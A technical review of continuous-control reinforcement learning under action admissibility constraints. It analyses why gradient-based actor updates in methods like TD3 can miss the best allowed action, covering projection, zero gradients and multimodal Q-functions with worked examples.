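# Choosing actions under admissibility constraints in continuous control: failures of gradient-based maximisation and value-based alternatives

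## The problem of choosing the best action when only some are allowed

In reinforcement learning, a controller called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In continuous control, the agent's outputs are real numbers, such as torques, steering angles or the power a battery delivers, and often only some values are allowed.

Suppose a motor can apply between 0 and 5 newton-metres to a shaft. Torques up to 2 newton-metres turn the shaft slowly and torques from 3 upwards turn it fast, but any torque in between holds it at a speed where it vibrates dangerously. The safe torques form two separate ranges, [0, 2] and [3, 5], and the controller has to find the best torque across both. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated pendulums and a hopping robot for which certain ranges of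 action are also unsafe, with good actions on either side of them.

Such a controller can fail in three ways. It may lack information about which torques are safe. It may lack a mechanism to prevent it from applying an unsafe one. Even if it has both and applies only safe torques, it may still settle on a mediocre torque in one range when a much better one lies in the other.

### States, actions and values

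At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (for the motor, say, the speed and load of the shaft), outputs an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r(s_i, a_i).$$

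With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for a little over a third of its face value.

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. Hold the state fixed and let the action vary, and the Q-function becomes a curve over torques, or a surface when there are several motors. This is the value landscape of that state. For the best possible policy the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

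$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big],$$

which ties the value of an action now to the value of the best action one step later. Q-learning turns the equation into a training rule. After each observed transition $(s,a,r,s')$ the algorithm computes a target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ from its current estimate, then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$.

Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) point out in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* that the agent needs the maximum Q-value both to compute the learning target and to act, because the best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. Finding that action is called the max-Q problem. It is easy when the actions form a short list. With ten permitted torques, the algorithm computes ten Q-values and picks the torque with the highest, and forbidding a torque only requires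 removing it from the list.

An algorithm cannot check every action in a continuous range one by one. Dividing the range into steps works for one motor, but a robot arm with six joints and ten torque levels per joint has a million combinations. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), called training a Q-network on such large action sets "likely intractable". It also objected that naive discretisation discards information about the structure of the action space, for instance that a torque of 1.9 is close to one of 2.0.

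### An actor in place of the maximum

Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, supplied the substitute that DDPG and its successors use. Maximising the Q-function exactly would require a global search at every step. Their method instead shifts the policy a little in the direction in which the Q-function rises. A network called the actor, $\mu_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, outputs one action for each state, and a second network, the critic, estimates the Q-function. The chain rule then gives the update direction for the actor:

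$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\, \nabla_\phi \mu_\phi(s)\; \nabla_a Q^{\mu}(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\phi(s)} \Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_a Q$ is the direction in which to change the torque to increase the expected return. The factor $\nabla_\phi \mu_\phi$ converts that change into a change in the network's parameters, and the expectation averages over the states that the agent visits. Silver and colleagues proved the deterministic policy gradient theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, this formula is exactly the gradient of the expected return $J$. It needs no further term to account for the new policy leading the agent into different states. One of these conditions is that $Q$ has a gradient with respect to the action.

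The theorem applies to the true Q-function. With a learned critic, the update may not follow the true gradient or even improve the policy. When the states come from stored experience collected by a different policy, the formula is an approximation that drops a term. The gradient is also local, so at a torque of 1.8 it can indicate that 1.9 would be better, but it gives no information about 3.4.

This way of improving an action, or the actor that outputs it, is called gradient-based action maximisation. The actor's choice also replaces the maximising action in the critic's learning target, which becomes $r + \gamma Q(s', \mu_\phi(s'))$. An actor that misses the best action therefore acts badly and also makes the critic's targets too low for the best policy.

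### One update of TD3

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced the standard algorithm of this kind, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. Korkmaz and colleagues count it among the most widely adopted methods for continuous control, and *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on controlling dynamical systems with varying parameters, still describes the same update.

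TD3 is designed to reduce overestimation. Every critic has errors, and maximising over its estimates tends to pick actions whose errors are positive, so the targets drift upwards. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that training an actor to follow the critic's gradient produces the same overestimation as taking an explicit maximum. TD3 therefore keeps two critics, $Q_{\theta_1}$ and $Q_{\theta_2}$, one actor, and a slowly changing copy of each, called a target network and marked below with a prime. One pass runs as follows, with the settings from the original experiments.

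1. The agent applies the actor's output plus Gaussian exploration noise of scale 0.1, and stores the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a buffer.
2. The algorithm draws 100 stored transitions at random.
3. For each of them the target actor outputs an action for $s'$, and the algorithm adds noise of scale 0.2, clipped to ±0.5: $\tilde a = \mu_{\phi'}(s') + \epsilon$.
4. Both target critics evaluate $\tilde a$, and the lower value enters the target: $y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i'}(s', \tilde a)$.
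5. Both critics take a step that reduces the squared error $(y - Q_{\theta_i}(s,a))^2$.
6. On every second pass the actor takes a step up the gradient of the first critic, using the formula of the previous section averaged over the batch. The target networks then move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current ones.

Taking the minimum can make the critic underestimate the value of actions. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this better than overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so the errors in their values do not spread. How much the minimum helps depends on the task. Removing it cut the average return from about 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but raised it slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

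The noise in step 3 relies on similar actions having similar values, which is doubtful at the edge of a safe range. If the motor's torques are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as is common, noise of scale 0.2 corresponds to half a newton-metre. The noise then moves a target action of exactly 2 newton-metres into the forbidden band nearly half of the time, so the critic's target includes values for torques that the motor must never apply. TD3 as published does not check whether the noisy action is allowed.

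### Shapes of the admissible set

The admissible set $A(s)$ contains the actions allowed in state $s$; all others are inadmissible. With it the max-Q problem becomes

$$\max_{a \in A(s)} Q(s,a),$$

and the restriction applies to the learning target as well as to the action that the agent takes. An algorithm that restricts only its own behaviour, and still maximises over everything in the target, credits states with returns that no permitted action can earn.

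A general way to describe the set of allowed actions is with inequalities $g_i(s,a) \le 0$ and equalities $h_j(s,a) = 0$, as *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) does for problems from operations research. The difficulty of searching this set depends largely on its shape.

The simplest admissible set is a box, in which each component of the action has its own lower and upper limit. Standard software keeps actions inside a box by passing the actor's output through the hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplying by the limit. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) observe in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that this method cannot express a limit on a weighted sum of components. One example is a cap $P$ on a robot's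 total mechanical power, $\sum_i \omega_i \tau_i \le P$, where $\omega_i$ and $\tau_i$ are the speed and torque of joint $i$. Such a limit makes a flat cut through the box, and several flat cuts together make a convex polytope, $\{a : Ca \le b\}$ for a matrix $C$ and a vector $b$. In any convex set, whether its sides are flat or curved, the straight line between two admissible actions stays inside the set, so an agent can move gradually from a poor admissible action to a good one without leaving it.

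A set made up of separate ranges, like the motor's two, lacks that property, since 2 and 3 newton-metres are both admissible but their average is not. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, note that a finite union of boxes can approximate practically any bounded set to any accuracy, but the complexity of the approximation grows exponentially with the number of action components.

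Any of these shapes may also change with the state. The power cap, for example, tilts as the joint speeds change. Rate-limited actuators are a less obvious case. Each new command may differ from the last by at most $\delta$, so the box of allowed commands moves at every step. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) points out that methods built for a stable set do not carry over directly. Including the previous command in the state restores the form $A(s)$ but makes the state larger.

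When the constraint represents safety, the set of allowed actions must also account for what can happen after each action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as verified only if every state it can lead to also has a verified action available. Otherwise, a series of permitted actions could leave the agent in a state with no safe action. Their verification may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. The best verified action can therefore be worse than the best safe action, and a better search over verified actions cannot recover the difference.

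### What happens to an inadmissible proposal

The proposed action is the one the agent outputs, and the executed action is the one the environment applies after any correction. If the agent proposes a torque of 2.4 newton-metres, the outcome depends on the system around the agent.

| Treatment | Result for a proposal of 2.4 newton-metres |
|---|---|
| Void | The command has no effect, and the shaft coasts |
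| Default | The motor applies a preset torque, such as 0, or a random safe one |
| Projection | The motor applies 2, the closest admissible torque |
| Fallback controller | A separate controller takes over and, for instance, brakes the shaft |
| Penalty | The reward drops, but the motor still applies 2.4 unless one of the other treatments is also in place |

A system keeps moving even under a void command. Krasowski and colleagues remark that "taking no action" usually counts as an action in its own right, most often the zero vector. For a car approaching a bend, zero steering may be the worst choice available. Fallback controllers have a practical advantage in fast or complex settings, where there is no time to compute the whole safe set and one action known to be safe has to do.

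Projection requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step, $\arg\min_{a' \in A(s)} \lVert a' - a \rVert$. This is a quadratic programme for linear constraints and a convex programme for other convex constraints, and both are routine to solve. If the allowed set consists of separate regions, the problem is non-convex. Stolz and colleagues describe this case as NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently as the problem grows. The projected action can also jump when the proposal changes slightly. If the allowed set has a gap between 2 and 3, a proposal of 2.49 becomes 2 and one of 2.51 becomes 3.

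These treatments change which actions the agent tries. Projection sends every proposal between 2 and 2.5 to torque 2, so the edges of the set receive far more trials than the interior. Replacing a proposal with a uniformly random safe action spreads the trials out but loses whatever the agent had learned about which actions to try. Action masking restricts the policy's choices before it selects an action, so the policy never proposes an inadmissible one.

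The designer must also decide which action to record for learning. Krasowski and colleagues list four practices: recording the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, the executed action, or both the second and third. If the critic trains on proposed actions, it learns the value of the motor and its correction mechanism as one system. All proposals between 2 and 2.5 then have the same value, so the gradient there is zero, which is called the zero-gradient problem. If the critic trains on executed actions, it has no data from the forbidden band. Kasaura and colleagues note that the critic's values for uncorrected proposals there are ill-defined, although the simplest actor update relies on those values.

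### Known and inferred sets

Kasaura and colleagues define action-constrained reinforcement learning as a setting in which the agent knows $A(s)$ in advance and every action it executes, including during training, must lie in $A(s)$. Stolz and colleagues also assume the set is given in each state. In other settings, the agent may know less. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a closed-form expression that a program can check, from implicit ones, for which the system has to learn a function that judges state-action pairs.

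An agent between these cases has a checker that only accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. With a fallback controller, this is enough to enforce safety, but it is poorly suited to finding the best admissible action because each answer covers a single point. An agent with even less information sees only rewards and next states. If a shaft fails to speed up, for example, the agent has to infer that a torque of 2.4 newton-metres was not allowed.

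How much information an agent has about the admissible set $A(s)$ is independent of how strictly the constraint is enforced. A motor's firmware can block every unsafe torque without reporting it, so the constraint is fully enforced but the agent has no information about it. Another agent may have the exact formula for $A(s)$ while only a penalty discourages it from choosing actions outside the set.

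### Limits per step and limits on accumulated cost

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning addresses a different kind of constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as one of the most popular formulations a limit on expected accumulated cost. Each action incurs a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$, and the policy must satisfy

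$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs and $\xi$ a budget. Part of the appeal is technical. The cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so an algorithm can subtract the cost, multiplied by a price, from the reward and train almost as usual. The formulation suits total energy consumption, which is the example in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022); for avoiding accidents the same paper calls for a constraint at every step.

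Per-step constraints have a weaker and a stricter form. The weaker form limits the expected cost at each step. If a torque in the forbidden band costs 1 and any other costs 0, a policy that picks a forbidden torque with probability 0.01 at each step satisfies a limit of 0.01. The stricter form, which includes admissible sets, requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi$ with probability one at every step. Wachi and colleagues include a version of it in which the threshold varies over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

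*FISAR* (2020) rewrites a per-step constraint as a cumulative one. It assigns a cost of 1 to each violation and 0 otherwise, sums the costs over a finite horizon without discounting, and requires the total to be zero. Since no cost is negative, the total is zero only if every step satisfies the constraint. The two constraints are therefore equivalent for the finished policy, but the training methods are not interchangeable. Algorithms that learn a constraint from its costs have to violate it first, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that such methods can be unsafe early in training.

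## Analysis of why following the gradient can miss the best allowed action

An actor that follows the gradient can settle on a poor admissible action even if the critic's values are exact. Each worked example below uses an exact Q-function, so any poor result must come from the search or from how inadmissible proposals are handled.

### Void actions and separate peaks

Suppose the environment replaces every inadmissible proposal with the same default action $d$, which for a void command is usually zero. All inadmissible proposals then have the same consequences, and the value of a proposal becomes

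$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} Q(s,a) & \text{if } a \in A(s),\\ Q(s,d) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The value is constant across actions outside the admissible set, so its gradient there is zero. If the set consists of separate regions, each region whose best action is better than the default has at least one local maximum. The value usually jumps at the edges of the regions, so it has no gradient there, and the deterministic policy gradient theorem does not apply.

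A neural network that learns this landscape turns the jumps into steep slopes. A smooth function with two peaks is therefore a fair model of what the actor has to climb:

$$Q(a) = 0.4\,e^{-\left(\frac{a+0.6}{0.15}\right)^2} + e^{-\left(\frac{a-0.6}{0.15}\right)^2}, \qquad a \in [-1,1].$$

The lower peak, at −0.6, has a value of 0.4 and the higher one, at 0.6, a value of 1.0. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the action by a step size $\eta$ times the slope,

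$$Q'(a) = -\frac{2}{0.0225}\left[0.4\,(a+0.6)\,e^{-\left(\frac{a+0.6}{0.15}\right)^2} + (a-0.6)\,e^{-\left(\frac{a-0.6}{0.15}\right)^2}\right].$$

At −0.3, the lower peak contributes −0.195 to the slope and the higher peak contributes about $10^{-14}$, so the action moves left. With $\eta = 0.01$, it comes within 0.01 of the lower peak after about 35 steps.

| Starting action | Slope there | Final action | Final value |
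|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.195 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| −0.1 | −0.00027 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.0000036 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.488 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The two basins of attraction meet at the lowest point between the peaks. Setting $Q'(a)=0$ there and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln 0.4 + \ln\frac{0.6+a}{0.6-a} = \frac{2.4\,a}{0.0225},$$

whose solution is $a \approx -0.009$. Every start to the left of this point ends at the lower peak, which is just under half of the range. Jain and colleagues measure such a failure by the difference between the highest Q-value in a state and the Q-value of the actor's choice. Here the difference is 0.6.

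Plain gradient ascent from 0 starts in the better basin, but the slope there is so small that it needs more than 350,000 steps to reach the higher peak. Adam, a common optimiser, enlarges small gradients and can cross such a plateau faster if all sampled states have similarly small slopes, but a flat state still contributes negligibly when others in the batch have steep slopes. A learned critic's errors are also much larger than a few millionths, so they mainly determine the direction of its slope around 0.

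### Projection and the zero-gradient problem

Projection removes the flat areas from the executed actions, since the environment only ever receives admissible ones. The difficulty moves to the actor's update. Write $P$ for the projection, so that the executed action is $P(\mu_\phi(s))$. If the critic trains on executed actions, the chain rule has one more factor than in the unconstrained case, as Kasaura and colleagues set out:

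$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\phi \mu_\phi(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=P(\mu_\phi(s))}\Big].$$

The new factor $M$ is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that describes how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly.

Take two action components, each limited to [−1, 1]. Projection onto this box clips each component separately. For a proposal of (1.4, 0.3) the executed action is (1, 0.3). A small change in the first component of the proposal leaves the executed action where it is, while a small change in the second carries over in full. The Jacobian is therefore

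$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the proposal is (1.4, 1.2), the executed action is the corner (1, 1). Small changes in either component of the proposal don't change the executed action, so every entry of $M$ is zero.

To see the consequences, let $Q(a) = -(a_1-0.2)^2-(a_2+0.4)^2$, which has a single peak of value 0 at (0.2, −0.4), well inside the box.

| Proposed action | Executed action | Gradient at the executed action | Gradient after the Jacobian |
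|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3) | (−0.6, −1.4) | (−0.6, −1.4) |
| (1.4, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | (−1.6, −1.4) | (0, −1.4) |
| (1.4, 1.2) | (1, 1) | (−1.6, −2.8) | (0, 0) |

Gradient ascent from (0.5, 0.3) reaches the peak. From (1.4, 0.3), the second component falls to −0.4 as it should, but the first stays at 1.4, so the executed action ends at (1, −0.4), with a value of −0.64. From (1.4, 1.2), neither component moves, and the value stays at −2.6. The critic's value correctly decreases towards the edge of the box in both components, but none of this gradient reaches the actor.

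The missing component does no harm if the Q-function rises outwards and the best admissible action lies on the edge, because an actor that has reached that action does not need to move inwards. It matters when better actions lie inside the admissible set.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the Jacobian for general smooth constraints. Under standard regularity conditions on the constraints,

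$$M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top .$$

The columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along the active constraints, those that hold the projected action in place. $H$ is the identity matrix plus a term for the curvature of those constraints. For flat constraints $H$ is the identity, so $M = NN^\top$. With one active flat constraint whose unit normal is $n$, $M$ equals $I - nn^\top$, which removes the part of the gradient along $n$ and keeps the rest. Where the active constraints leave no free direction, as in the corner of the box, $M$ is zero.

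Curved boundaries also weaken the gradient that remains. For a disc of radius $\rho$ and a proposal at distance $r > \rho$ from its centre, the formula gives $M = (\rho/r)\,NN^\top$. One task in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) limits the two torques of a simulated arm to $u_1^2+u_2^2 \le 0.05$, a disc of radius 0.22. At a proposal a distance of 1 from the centre, the gradient loses its radial part and 78 per cent of its sideways part.

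The problem occurs more often when the proposals lie farther from the admissible set. If the proposals for the two-component box are spread evenly over [−2, 2] in each component, a quarter of them are admissible, half lose one component of the gradient and a quarter lose both. If they are spread over [−4, 4], only 6 per cent are admissible and 56 per cent lose both components. Lin and colleagues, who introduced the zero-gradient problem to action-constrained learning, expect it to be worst early in training, because an untrained network may propose actions far from the set.

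In a simulated bike-sharing system, an agent distributes 150 bikes over five stations that hold up to 35 each, and the last layer of its actor projects the output onto the admissible allocations. During most of the training, the measured gradient of the value was close to zero at the layer's input but always non-zero at its output, and the agent learned almost nothing. The shape of the admissible set helps explain why. The stations have only 25 more places than there are bikes, so if every allocation has to use all the bikes and respect every station's capacity, the corners of the set are allocations such as (35, 35, 35, 35, 10). Most proposals far from the set project onto one of these corners, where the projection's Jacobian is zero, or onto an edge, where it preserves the gradient along only one direction.

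In the simplest case, actions only have to be non-negative, and the projection is identical to a rectified linear unit, a function that outputs zero for every negative input. Lin and colleagues compare this case to a familiar problem in which neural networks with such units stop learning.

If the gradient is zero in one state, the actor's proposal there can still change because the network's weights are shared across states. Updates from other states can move the proposal back to where the gradient is nonzero. This becomes unlikely when the gradient is zero in most states.

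#### Training the critic on proposed actions

The designer can instead treat the projection as part of the environment and train the critic on proposed actions. The actor's update then no longer includes a Jacobian, but a perfect critic represents $\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,P(a))$, whose gradient with respect to the proposal is again $M\,\nabla_a Q$, so the same direction is now missing from the critic's gradient.

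In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call the cause action aliasing and prove its effect for convex sets. Every point on the boundary has a normal cone, which contains the directions that lead straight away from the allowed set. The cone is a single ray on a flat side and a wedge at a corner. All proposed actions in the cone project to the same boundary point and have the same value, so the critic is flat along every ray of the cone.

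The two arrangements differ once the critic is imperfect. The Jacobian removes the same directions whatever the critic has learned, while a critic trained on proposals may keep some slope where the true function is flat. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that such errors may ease the problem, and their experiments support this to the extent that aliasing did more harm when the gradient passed through the projection. But an accidental slope can also point the wrong way, so it is a weak basis for a design.

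One state of a simulated quadrotor that has to balance illustrates both cases. In each case, a critic was fitted to the values in that state, and a single action then moved up the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without projection, the action reached the optimum, which was safe. With a critic trained on proposals, the action stopped outside the safe set, at a point that did not project to the optimum. With the gradient passed through the projection, the action made no progress perpendicular to the boundary and also missed the optimum.

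If the critic is trained on executed actions and the actor follows the critic's gradient at the uncorrected proposal, the gradient is rarely zero, but it is unreliable. Lin and colleagues attribute the slow learning of their projection baseline in a smaller, three-station bike-sharing system to these inaccurate gradients.

The problem also arises without a critic. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) trains policies in differentiable simulators, which compute the effect of an action on the reward directly. Its formula also includes the Jacobian of the safeguard, and the paper notes that the learning signal is reduced when this Jacobian has missing directions. Penalties on corrections, other mappings into the set and updates that bypass the Jacobian can all restore a signal.

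When the admissible set has a gap, projection combines this problem with that of separate peaks. In the motor's forbidden band, the value as a function of the proposed torque is flat on either side of 2.5 newton-metres and jumps at that point, so following the gradient cannot lead from 2 newton-metres to 3, even if 3 is much better.

### Effects on the learning target

An actor that stops at a local maximum also affects the estimated values of earlier actions, because the critic's target uses the value of the action the actor chooses. Suppose the next state has the two-peak landscape and the target actor outputs −0.6. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.99 \times 0.4 = 0.396$, while the best action would give a target of 0.99.

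The low target correctly evaluates the actor's own policy but underestimates what the agent could achieve, and this can change decisions elsewhere. Suppose an agent can go either to the two-peak state or to a state in which every action is worth 0.5. The second option has a value of 0.495. An agent with a perfect maximiser prefers the two-peak state, but an agent with the stuck actor prefers the other one. It then visits the two-peak state less often, so it collects less data from which it might learn to do better there. Jain and colleagues similarly describe agents with stuck actors as failing to explore trajectories with high rewards.

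Losses add up over time. Let $V^*(s)$ and $V^\mu(s)$ be the expected returns from state $s$ under the best policy and under the actor. Suppose that, measured with the optimal Q-function, the actor's choice falls short of the best one by $\Delta$ in every state it visits. Then

$$V^*(s) - V^\mu(s) = \Delta + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') - V^\mu(s')\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad V^*(s) - V^\mu(s) = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

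With $\Delta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total loss is 60. This is an extreme case, because in most tasks the choice is easy in many states.

How an algorithm keeps the target within the admissible set depends on the method. Markgraf and colleagues point out that if an actor-critic method trains its critic on executed actions, it has to project the next action before evaluating it. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues show that projecting an unconstrained maximiser can miss the best admissible action, so the algorithm has to search only within the set.

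#### Noise in TD3's targets

Because of the noise that TD3 adds to the target action, the target contains an average over the neighbourhood of that action. For a peak of height $h$ and width $w$ in the form used above, with the target action at its top, the average under Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ is

$$h\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+2\sigma^2}}.$$

Clipping the noise at ±0.5 hardly changes this for narrow peaks. For $w = 0.15$ and TD3's original $\sigma = 0.2$, the fraction is 0.47, so the value of the higher peak drops from 1.0 to 0.47 and that of the lower one from 0.4 to 0.19. The peaks keep their order only because they are equally wide. If the higher peak had a width of 0.05, its average would be 0.17, and an action leading to it would look worse than one leading to the lower, broader peak, even though the actor could obtain 1.0 from the first and only 0.4 from the second.

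Sharp boundaries have a similar effect. Suppose every action on an island 0.4 wide is worth 1, and the void actions around it are worth 0. A target action in the middle stays on the island with probability 0.68, so its target value is about a third too low. At the edge of the island, the target value is about half the true value.

Fujimoto and colleagues added the noise to keep the actor from exploiting narrow peaks that exist only because of errors in the critic, but the noise also smooths out narrow peaks that are real. Jain and colleagues therefore left it out of their variant of TD3, and adding it back reduced performance in their comparisons. Projecting the noisy action would keep the target inside the admissible set, but the target would still average over actions with different values.

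The averaging also does not help the actor move from one peak to another. It applies to the action in the next state, so it changes the value of reaching that state, but the value as a function of the current action still has separate peaks.

### Conditions under which gradient ascent succeeds

Gradient ascent on the action reaches the best admissible action if the Q-function is concave in the action and the admissible set is convex. A concave function lies on or below each of its tangent planes, so it has no separate lower peaks. The appropriate method is projected ascent, which takes a gradient step from an admissible action and projects the result back:

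$$a_{k+1} = P\big(a_k + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a_k)\big).$$

The reason can be written in a few lines. Lin and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe gap to measure how much improvement the gradient still promises within the set:

$$G(a) = \max_{z \in A(s)} \langle z - a,\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\rangle .$$

Projected ascent on a convex set stops only where the gap is zero, that is, where no admissible direction leads uphill. For a concave Q-function the tangent plane at $a$ is an upper bound, so for every admissible $z$

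$$Q(s,z) \le Q(s,a) + \langle z-a,\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\rangle \le Q(s,a) + G(a).$$

If the gap is zero, no admissible action has a higher value than $a$. The iterates approach such an action if the gradient changes smoothly and the step size is small enough, which is a standard result of convex optimisation.

Projected ascent avoids the zero-gradient problem because it moves the executed action itself. The actor's update instead changes a proposal outside the box, which can leave the executed action unchanged. In the box example above, the gradient through the projection was zero at the corner (1, 1). Projected ascent with a step size of 0.1 moves from that corner to (0.84, 0.72), and every further step reduces the distance to the peak by a fifth. A concave Q-function and a convex set therefore do not guarantee that an actor ending in a projection layer will find the best allowed action.

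Both conditions matter. The two-peak function is defined on a convex set but is not concave, and its gap at −0.6 is practically zero although a better action exists. Conversely, the motor's torque could have the concave value $Q(a) = -(a-3.2)^2$ on the non-convex set [0, 2] ∪ [3, 5]. From 1.8, projected ascent with a step size of 0.1 moves to 2.08, which projects back to 2. The next step moves to 2.24, which also projects back to 2, so the value remains at −1.44, while 3.2 newton-metres would give 0. A step size of 0.25 would move the action from 2 to 2.6, which projects to 3, but whether such a jump occurs depends on the width of the space between the two intervals.

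Concavity is sufficient for gradient ascent to find the maximum but not necessary, since ascent also works on any function with a single peak and no flat stretches. However, the shape of a learned Q-function is rarely known in advance. Some methods force the critic to be concave in the action, which makes its maximum easy to find. Jain and colleagues object that such a critic cannot represent several peaks, so when the true Q-function has more than one, the search finds the exact maximum of an inaccurate approximation.

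Convergence proofs for such algorithms do not establish that they reach a global maximum. Lin and colleagues prove that the policies of their tabular method never get worse and that the smallest gap so far shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of iterations. However, the gap is also zero at the lower of two peaks. Their proof also assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the action, which is false at the edge of a region of void actions. Jain and colleagues state that a form of policy iteration that compares several candidate actions converges to the optimal policy, but their proof shows only that the policy eventually stops changing, at an action where the gradient is zero.

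### Exploration noise, stochastic actors and larger networks

Exploration noise, a commonly suggested remedy, does not by itself move the actor from −0.6 to the better actions. Noise of scale 0.1 has to exceed 0.59 to reach the other basin, which happens about once in 600 million steps. Larger noise, or random actions at the start of training, can easily produce samples near 0.6, but these samples improve the critic, which the example already assumes is perfect. The actor's update uses the gradient at its own output, without the noise, and that gradient is zero at −0.6 however accurate the critic is near the other peak. Exploration can supply missing data, but to use the data, the algorithm also has to compare the values of distant actions.

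Restarting the networks gives the search a new starting point. In the two-peak example, this point has about an even chance of lying in the better basin. The new result may just as well be worse than the old one, and a plain restart does not compare them. Jain and colleagues tried full and partial resets of TD3 at three different intervals in a grid-world task, and none performed better than TD3 without resets.

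Soft actor-critic (SAC) has a stronger claim. Its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the training objective includes a bonus for randomness. For a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the two-peak function, ignoring the limits of the range, is

$$\frac{0.15}{w_\sigma}\left[0.4\,e^{-\left(\frac{m+0.6}{w_\sigma}\right)^2} + e^{-\left(\frac{m-0.6}{w_\sigma}\right)^2}\right], \qquad w_\sigma = \sqrt{0.15^2+2\sigma^2}.$$

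The actor climbs this smoother landscape. The lower peak disappears only when $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.42, so an actor that starts that broad and narrows slowly could end at the higher peak, although a policy that broad earns at most about 0.25. With a smaller spread, both peaks remain and the mean can get stuck at the lower one. Smoothing also favours broad peaks. If the higher peak had a width of only 0.05, a Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.42$ would earn more around the lower one, and narrowing from there would lead to the wrong action.

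Randomness can thus help, but it is not guaranteed to. Jain and colleagues describe the stochastic version of the problem as one where the distribution does not match the one implied by the Q-function as closely as it could. In their restricted locomotion tasks, SAC did better than TD3 in some cases and worse in others.

A stochastic actor reduces the zero-gradient problem more reliably, as long as its samples reach the admissible set. If the mean of the first component is 1.4 and its limit is 1, a standard deviation of 0.3 puts 9 per cent of the samples below the limit, where changing that component has an effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the share is 0.003 per cent. Markgraf and colleagues note that the flat critic also affects stochastic policies when the projection is part of the environment.

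A larger actor network may still settle on a poor action, because the peaks and valleys over actions come from the task and extra weights do not change them. Jain and colleagues distinguish this non-convexity from that of the loss in the network's weights. Large networks usually train well despite the second kind, and extra weights can make it easier to find a network that produces a desired output.

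A short calculation supports this. For a single state, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the weights changes the action by approximately

$$\delta a = \eta\,K\,\nabla_a Q(s,a), \qquad K = \frac{\partial \mu_\phi}{\partial \phi}\left(\frac{\partial \mu_\phi}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}.$$

With one action component, $K$ is a nonnegative number. A larger network may increase $K$ and move the action faster, but in the same direction as plain ascent. At −0.6 the gradient is zero, so the step is also zero. The extra weights don't provide a way around the valley between the peaks either, because the network's output changes continuously with its weights. Small changes to the weights therefore produce only actions near −0.6, none of which has a higher value.

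With many states, each update to the actor sums contributions from all of them, so the contribution from one state can push the action in another out of its basin. This may move the actor away from a poor peak or a good one.

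## Simulations in which some actions silently fail

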